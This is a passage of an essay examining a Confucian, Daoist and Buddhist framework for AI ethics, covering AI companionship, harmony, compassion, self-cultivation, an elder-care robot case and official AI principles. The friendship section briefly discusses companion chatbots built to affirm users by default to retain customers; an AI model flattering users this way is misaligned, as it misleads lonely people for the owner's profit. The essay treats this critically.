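Mencius graded love by closeness, but Li's argument needs a scale of moral ability. A mother puts her newborn child before a wise stranger, although the stranger has far better moral judgement. If closeness decides, a chatbot that someone has confided in for years would rank above a more scrupulous system she has never used. Li could reply that Confucians also recognise levels of moral attainment, for example by placing the noble person above the petty one. They do, but the argument then rests on that doctrine and gets little support from graded love.

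Li suggests two ways of making AI behave morally. Following Mencius, engineers could give it something like a kind heart, especially in systems that care for people. Following Xunzi, a later Confucian who thought that humans are bad by nature and need training, they could give it strict rules. Di Toro doubts the first approach. The Chinese word for heart, *xin*, covers thinking, emotion and desire, and Chinese philosophers do not separate these from the body. She asks whether a being that feels nothing can have empathy. Xunzi's approach avoids this problem because rules can govern a system's behaviour whether or not it feels anything, but a system that only follows rules is a weaker candidate for moral agency.

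### Intelligence and wisdom

If people and machines are both *wu*, Song still has to explain how they differ. Her slides compare them as follows:

| | Human intelligence | Machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | From experience and intention | From massive data, under human direction |
| Range | Applies knowledge across domains | Domain-specific, struggles to transfer |
| Strengths and limits | Biological constraints | Speed and scale |
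| Manner | Tolerates ambiguity, reflects, changes course | Linear, aimed at results |

She calls the human kind "yinyang intelligence", a phrase from Robin Wang, and the machine kind "straight-line intelligence".

The general-purpose models of 2026 have made the row on range out of date. In *An Onto-Relational-Sophic Framework for Governing Synthetic Minds*, Ning and Ding (2026) describe a shift from task-specific systems to models with "broad, flexible competence across reasoning, creative synthesis, and social interaction". "Linear" no longer fits well either, because a model that works on a problem for hours has to detect when an approach is failing and try another.

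Robin Wang's (2021) position was more open than Song's table suggests. In *Can a Machine Flow Like Dao?*, her chapter in Song's volume, she argues that AI cannot grasp *ziran*, the spontaneity that Laozi calls the law of the Dao. In the passages Di Toro quotes, she explains that flowing with the Dao depends on *shen*, a spirit that can inhabit the human body. Yet she thinks AI could learn from Daoism to go beyond binary logic and develop a yinyang intelligence that senses hidden forces and adapts to the unexpected. Wang used the phrase partly to describe a goal for machines, whereas Song uses it to distinguish humans from them.

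Whether machines can be spontaneous depends on what spontaneity requires. If it means adapting smoothly to surprises, machines already do this to some extent. Being trained doesn't disqualify them, since the cook in the *Zhuangzi* also needed years of practice before he could guide his knife through the gaps in the ox. If spontaneity requires *shen* in a living body, no improvement in performance will make a machine spontaneous, but only people who believe in *shen* have a reason to accept that conclusion. Wang's objection is also in tension with Song's first premise. Song says the Dao is immanent in all *wu*, and if that includes machines, it is unclear why they should be cut off from its flow.

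In her newer essay on human clarity, Wang describes a "dim knowing", the ability to pause before concluding and to leave a meaning unsettled when explaining it would distort it. She says that machines cannot choose to dim themselves. Chatbots do sometimes decline to answer or admit that they are unsure, so her claim depends on whether these are choices and whether there is a subject making them.

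Song also distinguishes intelligence (智) from wisdom (慧). For her, intelligence is competence, efficiency and maximising, and it leads towards the "trans-human", a person enhanced by technology. Wisdom means understanding human limits, with the potential "to intuit the essence of self and attain transcendence", and it leads to the enlightened person.

The second part of that description has a Buddhist background. Buddhists generally deny that a person has a permanent self. They see the self as a stream of bodily and mental events, and believe that clinging to it causes suffering. Insight (*prajñā* in Sanskrit) means seeing this directly, which is different from being able to explain it. Chinese Chan Buddhists, whose school became Zen in Japan, speak of seeing one's own nature, and Song's "essence of self" is probably closest to that. Cheng (2026) applies the idea to AI in *Reconsidering Intelligence*,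 arguing that a system could reproduce the Buddha's words without gaining any wisdom, because it would remain an object with no consciousness.

Cheng makes autonomy the decisive test and describes AI as bound by programmed instructions. Song can't easily use that test, since she lists autonomy among the features of active *wu*. A Buddhist also can't simply say that humans have a self and machines don't, if nobody has a permanent self. Suffering is a better basis for the distinction, because Buddhist practice starts from suffering and a system that never suffers has nothing to be freed from.

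The distinction still holds without the claims about domains and transfer, but as a claim about machines it now depends on their lack of experience, which Song asserts and nobody knows how to test. It is better supported as advice to humans. If machines can easily supply competence, people have more reason to ask what competence is for, and that would be true even if a machine turned out to be wise.

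### Friendship and the companies that sell it

Song mostly uses the word "companions", but in her *Noema* essay she writes "companions or friends", and one of the Chinese words on her slide, 友伴, includes the character for friend. Objections to friendship with AI therefore apply to her view too.

The best-known objection to friendship with AI is that friends must care about each other, which software doesn't do. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, report the usual answer, that such a relationship may be one-sided and still involve real love. Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, find no good reason to oppose such friendships in principle, though they allow that there may be practical reasons to worry if these friendships become widespread. The Korean philosopher Heisook Kim (2025), in *Philosophizing in the Era of AI*, suggests that whether a robot's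 emotions are genuine may matter less than people assume, since no one can be certain of another human's feelings either. This comparison overstates the similarity, because people have bodies and histories like one another's, which is some evidence that they have similar feelings, while a chatbot may sound warm because that helps to keep customers.

Song has the simpler reply that Zhang Zai never expected things to love him back, so companionship in her sense does not have to be mutual. But this means an AI companion in that sense may offer very little of what a lonely person hopes for from a friend.

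A Confucian can object on other grounds. Bella Pei Wang (2026), in *A Confucian Critique of AI (Perpetual) Friendship*, argues that friendship extends self-cultivation, which requires solitude. The *Great Learning* and the *Doctrine of the Mean*, two Confucian classics, tell the noble person to be watchful when alone, because he can see only then whether his goodness is sincere or for show. Two people who have each cultivated themselves this way can improve one another as friends. An AI companion offered with the promise that users will never be alone takes away the time they need for this, and Wang calls the promise "morally corrosive".

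Other scholars of Confucianism are more hopeful. Di Toro cites Zhu Qin and colleagues, who argue that social robots could help people cultivate humaneness, since people become good by reflecting on their dealings with others. Song shares this hope because she values AI as an occasion for self-examination. The two views can both be right about different products. A system that questions its user's excuses and then leaves her to think might help, while one that is always ready to chat probably would not.

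Companies have reasons to build AI companions that affirm their users. ESSEC Metalab, part of a French business school, calls loneliness "a market condition" and says that AI companions sell because they are available on demand, tailored to the user and designed to affirm by default. This default is nearly the opposite of what Confucius recommended, since he warned against flatterers and valued upright friends. ESSEC Metalab adds that any rejection comes from the company, as users of the companion app Replika discovered.

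Song would hardly approve of such products. She criticises the drive to maximise wealth in the *Noema* essay, and in her lecture she associates maximising with intelligence rather than wisdom. She uses "companion" to describe an attitude to everything that exists, but the word is easily borrowed to describe an aim for a product. In the same collection as Song's chapter, her colleague Jennifer Bourne writes that people could come to see care robots as "genuine companions" if designers adapt them to local culture.

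The idea of oneness makes the confusion harder to clear up. Song traces AI systems back to the Dao, but they reach people through companies that own them, set their behaviour and can withdraw them. Unlike someone who regards a stone as a companion, a person who regards a chatbot as one also has a relationship with its owner, who may profit from that attachment. Song leaves the owner out of the argument for companionship.

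## Harmony, compassion and self-cultivation as a basis for governing AI

Regulators can set limits on the companies that sell AI companions, but they need values to decide what those limits should be. Song thinks many of the bodies now writing AI principles want to decide this for everyone. Her example is the European Commission's white paper of February 2020, which called for AI "based on European rules and values".

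The Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance*, a report on a forum in Hangzhou, includes the computer scientist Yao Xin's count of 101 guidance documents on AI that governments, universities and companies issued between 2010 and 2020. Transparency was a keyword in 86 of them, and justice and fairness in 82. The count does not show whether these organizations reached the same values independently or borrowed them from one another.

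Song's complaint applies to China too. Di Toro finds the Western documents more assertive, but notes that every government and body in her comparison proposes its values for the whole world. China's foreign ministry addressed its 2022 position paper on AI ethics to all countries. Song wants values that all of humanity can share, so her objection must be to the way one region's values become universal, or to what those values leave out.

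### Three requirements for foundational values

Song sets three requirements for foundational values. They must address all beings, not only humans, so she wants the discussion to go beyond individuals, civil organisations and even nation-states. They must also stay open, inclusive and adaptive, and they must rest on Oneness.

The first requirement concerns whom the values cover, the second how easily people can revise them, and the third why anyone should hold them. The third is hard to reconcile with the second. A Christian or a Muslim may agree that all things have one maker but still believe that God set humans apart. If inclusive values have to rest on Oneness, they leave out many of the people they are meant to include.

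The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights faced the same difficulty in 1948. One of them, the Chinese diplomat P. C. Chang, brought Confucian ideas into the discussion but argued for keeping God out of the text so that people of different faiths could accept it. Song could treat Oneness the same way, keeping it as her own reason for the values and letting other people have their own.

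### Harmony without conformity

The first value Song proposes is harmony (和), which she explains with a saying of Confucius from the *Analects*: the noble person is in harmony with others but does not conform to them, while the petty person conforms but is not in harmony. The *Zuozhuan*, an old chronicle, illustrates the difference with a story about a duke who boasts that one of his ministers is in perfect harmony with him. His adviser Yan Ying replies that the man merely agrees with him. Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup, which a cook makes by balancing water, vinegar, salt and meat, and says nobody would eat a soup of water flavoured with more water.

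Li Chenyang similarly describes harmony as a process that people have to keep up "with creative tension". He contrasts it with the harmony of Pythagoras and Plato, in which each part has a fixed place in an order that already exists.

For Song, harmony in AI ethics means that people should "temper" their urge to dismiss values and practices unlike their own. So she applies it first to the people who make the rules, and only then to relations between people and machines. Europeans and Chinese might set different rules for the same product without either side treating the other as backward. But some practices deserve criticism, so harmony needs a limit, and Song doesn't say where it lies. Without one, a government that uses facial recognition to track a religious minority could appeal to harmony to deflect foreign criticism.

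The Chinese state also uses the word "harmony" for its own purposes. Hu Jintao made a "harmonious society" his slogan in 2004, and internet users soon joked that censors had "harmonised" the posts they deleted. In 2019 an expert group working for China's science ministry put human-machine harmony into its principles for AI. In *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, interprets the phrase in light of an earlier state plan that called for "public opinion guidance". Inferring from the wording, it cautiously suggests that the phrase may signal an intention to prepare society for more monitoring.

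Dellios and Ferguson, in *The Confucian Counsellor*, use Confucian values to argue against this kind of control. They call the use of AI to "harmonize" society artificially Legalist, after the ancient Chinese school that relied on strict laws and punishments. Yan Ying would have agreed, since a government that silences its critics has achieved conformity and lost harmony. But citizens can't enforce his idea of harmony in court. A right to speak gives them a legal claim against the government, whereas officials can usually decide for themselves whether society is harmonious. Song does not discuss this danger in the *Noema* essay or the Tokyo lecture, which is a serious gap in a proposal about governance.

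### Compassion and conflicts between values

Song's second value is compassion, the central virtue of Mahayana Buddhism. She quotes the Dalai Lama, who says compassion involves no condescension and denotes "a feeling of connection with others". Unlike someone who pities a beggar and looks down on him, someone who feels compassion knows that she suffers too and that their lives are connected.

Compassion makes up for a weakness in harmony, which is that a society can look calm while people in it are suffering. For example, an automated system could refuse welfare payments to thousands of people who are too tired or ill to protest. A regulator who cared only about harmony might not notice the harm, but would if they also asked who was suffering.

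The two values together still leave many conflicts unresolved. *Confucian Robotic Ethics* (Liu, 2023) describes an experiment with a rule that set no priorities. Following Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not let a human come to harm, Alan Winfield and colleagues programmed a robot to keep other robots, which stood in for humans, from falling into a hole. The robot rescued a single "human" in danger, but when there were two, it hesitated in almost half the trials and both fell in. A regulator guided only by compassion faces a similar problem when helping one person means harming another.

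More familiar principles also have this problem. Yao Xin told the Hangzhou forum that different measures of fairness can conflict, and that a fairer model may be less accurate. But researchers have developed ways to measure fairness, and they published more than 100 peer-reviewed papers on fairness in machine learning in 2020 alone. An engineer can therefore test a hiring system against several definitions of fairness, while Song offers no comparable test for harmony.

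### Reforming people first

Self-cultivation is the third line of thinking Song uses to explain China's relative calm about AI, and it bears most directly on what people should do. Drawing on the philosopher Thomé Fang, she says that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism all emphasise self-restraint, constant introspection and the endless pursuit of sagehood. In the *Noema* essay, she writes that humans "may be the crux of the problem" and will not be able to make morally sound AI unless they are ethically reflective and responsible themselves.

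By the time of the Tokyo lecture, Song's "first order priority" had become "collective human self-introspection". For her, this includes rethinking basic notions, resetting core values, revisiting the purpose of education and introducing "wisdom education". She does not describe a syllabus for it, but her distinction between intelligence and wisdom suggests that students would learn about human limits and ask what their skills are for.

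Wisdom education is about the closest Song comes to proposing a policy. In the essay and the lecture, she names no regulator, law, treaty or technical standard. She says that respect for natural ways of life should guide AI and sometimes suppress it, which could justify rules, but she does not propose any.

Some of AI's problems start with people. One of Yao's examples is the bias against women in Amazon's recruitment software, which caused an uproar in 2018. Song makes the stronger claim that good AI requires good character. Other fields get good results without that requirement. For example, building codes and inspections keep bridges standing even when some of the engineers are vain or greedy.

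Confucius said that if rulers lead people with regulations and punishments, people will avoid the punishments but feel no shame, whereas if rulers lead them with virtue and ritual, they will feel shame and correct themselves. A company that obeys the letter of a safety rule while looking for a way around it avoids punishment in the same way. His point is a good reason to want virtue as well as rules, but it doesn't justify delaying rules until people are virtuous.

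#### Whether AI could make people better

Some Confucians start with the ethics of the machine itself. Liu writes that machine ethics applies ethical codes to artificial moral agents, "not to their designers". She would give robots a few fixed traits, their "virtues", and many examples of what virtuous people have done. Song would presumably also want to know about the people who choose those examples.

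Stephen Angle, who contributed to both editions of Song's book, reverses her question and asks what AI might do for human character. Warp, Weft, and Way lists his chapter as "Can Artificial Intelligence Lead Us to Genuine Virtue? A Confucian Perspective". The word "genuine" is important because, for a Confucian, virtue depends on feeling as well as conduct. Even if an app got a man to phone his mother every Sunday, it would still matter whether he cared about her.

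Liu is hopeful, and Di Toro quotes one of her rules for robots, that they must help people "in their pursuit of moral improvement". Gan Chunsong is more doubtful. Di Toro reports his view that joy and frustration are part of learning, and that pupils learn to restrain their desires through their relationship with a teacher. If pupils hand their learning over to AI, education loses this social function.

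*A Fundamental Difference between Virtuous Humans and Virtuous Robotic AI Systems* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that a robot can exhibit virtue but remains fundamentally different from a virtuous person because people design it for specific functions. Confucius said that the noble person is not a tool, whereas a machine built for a function is a tool. The argument applies better to a robot that lifts patients than to a general-purpose chatbot.

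If AI can help people improve even a little, they would not need to finish reforming themselves before building it, because building and using AI could be part of the reform. This would loosen Song's order, which puts self-reform first. She partly accepts this already, since she values AI systems as catalysts for self-examination.

#### Competition

Competition is a harder problem for self-cultivation. Song asks people to replace their "zero-sum competition mentality", as though competition were mainly a state of mind. But a chief executive without this mentality still loses customers if her rivals release a product first, and a general without it still has to consider the other side's weapons.

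Liu Xiao, of McGill University, gave the Hangzhou forum two examples of what happens to ethical concerns inside a company. Google dismissed the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru after a dispute with managers over a paper she had written. At Facebook, according to the journalist Karen Hao, efforts to stop algorithms from spreading falsehoods conflicted with a business that depended on keeping users engaged. Both companies had people who had thought hard about ethics, but those people did not control the incentives.

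Zhao Tingyang at least proposes a way to restrain dangerous actions, through a world political order strong enough to do so. Song's best defence is that people have to want such an order, negotiate it and keep to it even when they could gain by cheating, which takes character. Self-cultivation can therefore help agreements between firms or states, but it can't replace them.

### A care robot for an elderly mother

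About 310 million people in China, 22 percent of the population, were 60 or older in 2024, according to *人工智能+中国式养老的理论转向、算法风险与赋能路径* (Zhu Hui and Wu Zirui, 2026), a paper on AI in elder care. Suppose one of them is an 82-year-old widow who lives alone and whose daughter works in a distant city. The daughter wants to buy her a robot that helps her out of bed, reminds her to take her medicine, chats with her in the evening and sends reports to the daughter's phone. A regulator has to decide the terms on which a company may sell the robot.

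#### What a Confucian would worry about

In Confucian ethics, a daughter's duties come from being a daughter, and she cannot simply hire someone else to carry them out. Confucius complained that people of his day thought they were filial if they kept their parents fed. He said people feed their dogs and horses too, so without reverence there is no difference. A robot could feed someone's parents, but food without reverence would not meet Confucius's standard.

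In *Artificial Intelligence, Emotion, and Order*, his chapter in Song's English volume, Gan (2021) counts new technology among the forces that have begun new eras in history. In an earlier essay, which Di Toro summarises, Gan argues that AI cannot be an emotional intelligence and that it threatens the family's role in educating its members. He wants Chinese philosophers to propose affection for relatives, family ties and filial piety as values for humanity's future development. Di Toro notes that other thinkers prefer to leave filial piety out of AI ethics because it belongs to human families and their feelings. The two views are compatible if the aim is to protect children's filial piety rather than to give it to robots.

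Wang Jue (2024), in *机器人养老是解决老龄化问题的出路吗?*, frames the choice as whether robots take over roles that belong to people or assist the people who fill them. *Too Perfect to Be Like a Human?* warns that robots that offer emotional care may weaken the family's sense of responsibility. Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, welcomes care robots if they give old people more good time with those they love. He suggests that designers could make the robots ugly rather than cute to keep old people from growing attached to them. Song's colleague Jennifer Bourne, who hopes that well-adapted care robots can become "genuine companions", would want almost the opposite design.

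#### What Song's values would ask

Song has not applied her values to a case like this, but they suggest some questions. A regulator guided by harmony would consider all the relationships involved and ask whether the daughter visits more or less after the robot arrives. Because harmony is not conformity, the mother's dislike of the robot would count even if everyone else found it convenient. Compassion would direct attention to the mother's loneliness, and self-examination to why so many parents live far from their children.

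These questions can have conflicting answers. If the robot comforts the mother every evening and the daughter therefore visits less, compassion may favour the robot while concern for the family counts against it. Song does not say which should take priority. A regulator also cannot easily make people fulfil their duties to their parents, although China has tried. Since 2013, Chinese law has required family members who live apart from elderly relatives to visit or send greetings often.

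#### What a rights-based rule would ask

A rule based on rights starts with the mother as an individual. China's Personal Information Protection Law is an example. As the legal scholar Xu Ke explained at the Hangzhou forum, it requires informed consent and allows no more detailed profiling than necessary. People can refuse automated decisions, ask for an explanation and have a human step in. Under such a rule, the company would need the mother's own agreement before it recorded her, even if her daughter wanted to watch her. If the company recorded her without it, the mother could bring a complaint for an official to decide.

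But a rights-based rule would not apply if the daughter stopped coming, because no one would have violated a right. Elder argues in *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots* that a care robot should not serve the patient's preferences when doing so damages her relationships, because filial piety includes a duty to remonstrate with parents who are in the wrong. If the mother wanted the robot to agree every night that her son was worthless, a rule that protected only her choices would allow this. Confucians would object, though many people would be uneasy about a machine that corrects its owner's feelings about her family.

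Westerners can make this kind of objection from the ethics of care, which Carol Gilligan, Nel Noddings and others have developed since the 1980s. It starts from dependence and relationships instead of separate individuals. *AI 阿铁可以行孝吗* ("Can the AI A-Tie Practise Filial Piety?") evaluates robot care by both this ethics and the Confucian one. Confucians also specify in detail what particular family members owe each other. Care ethicists mostly avoid doing so, partly because fixed family roles have so often left caregiving to daughters.

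Song's friends in the dialogues have gone further than she has in proposing institutional change. Chen Xiaoping, the roboticist who opened the series in 2017, told the Hangzhou forum that the market serves elder care badly because there is too little profit in it. He argued that ethical constraints on companies can deal with biased algorithms or insecure data, but not with deep conflicts between commerce and ethics. He wants a system of innovation that combines market and non-market forces to serve public justice. His proposal bears on the widow's case more directly than harmony does, because it might determine whether anyone builds a robot she needs and can afford.

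### How official texts compare

Several official documents contain ideas close to Song's. Nothing suggests that she influenced them, and China's 2019 principles already used the language of harmony before her book came out. The table draws on Di Toro's comparison.

| Document | On human beings | On relationships and the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines, 2019 | "unique and inalienable moral status of primacy" | The common good, with respect for living beings |
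| China's Ethical Norms, 2021 | People-centred, with humans ultimately responsible | "human–computer harmony and friendliness", ecological sustainability |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Human dignity and well-being | "interdependent values", cultural pluralism, the environment |

China's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, issued by a national expert committee, also call for people to practise "self-reflection and self-discipline" at every stage of an AI system's life. The norms combine this form of self-cultivation with privacy, security, fairness and accountability, the usual contents of Western lists, so the committee evidently saw no need to choose between them.

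Di Toro emphasizes the difference between European "primacy" and a Chinese "people-centred" approach that does not claim humans rank first. The wording does differ, but the Chinese committee still put human welfare at the top of its list. Neither document fully meets Song's first requirement, since both are mainly about what AI should do for people.

UNESCO's Recommendation comes closest to what Song asks for. Twenty-four experts from all continents prepared it, and they described their framework as multicultural and evolving, which nearly meets her second requirement. They also wrote that every human belongs to a greater whole. They based the framework on human dignity and the prevention of harm, without any doctrine of Oneness. Western environmental thinkers had reached similar conclusions through different reasoning. In 1949 the American forester Aldo Leopold asked people to see themselves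 as plain members of a community that includes soil, water, plants and animals. So Song is right that many AI principles neglect relationships and the non-human world, but Western ethics also has ideas that can correct this.

Binding rules on human-like AI need more precise wording than any of these texts offers. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and emotional exchange. The draft would require companies to remind users that they are talking to a machine, intervene when someone becomes dependent on it, and help elderly users name an emergency contact. It would also bar companies from simulating an elderly user's relatives. A Confucian could support that ban because no machine can fill a daughter's role, as could a consumer lawyer concerned about swindlers who pose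 as relatives.
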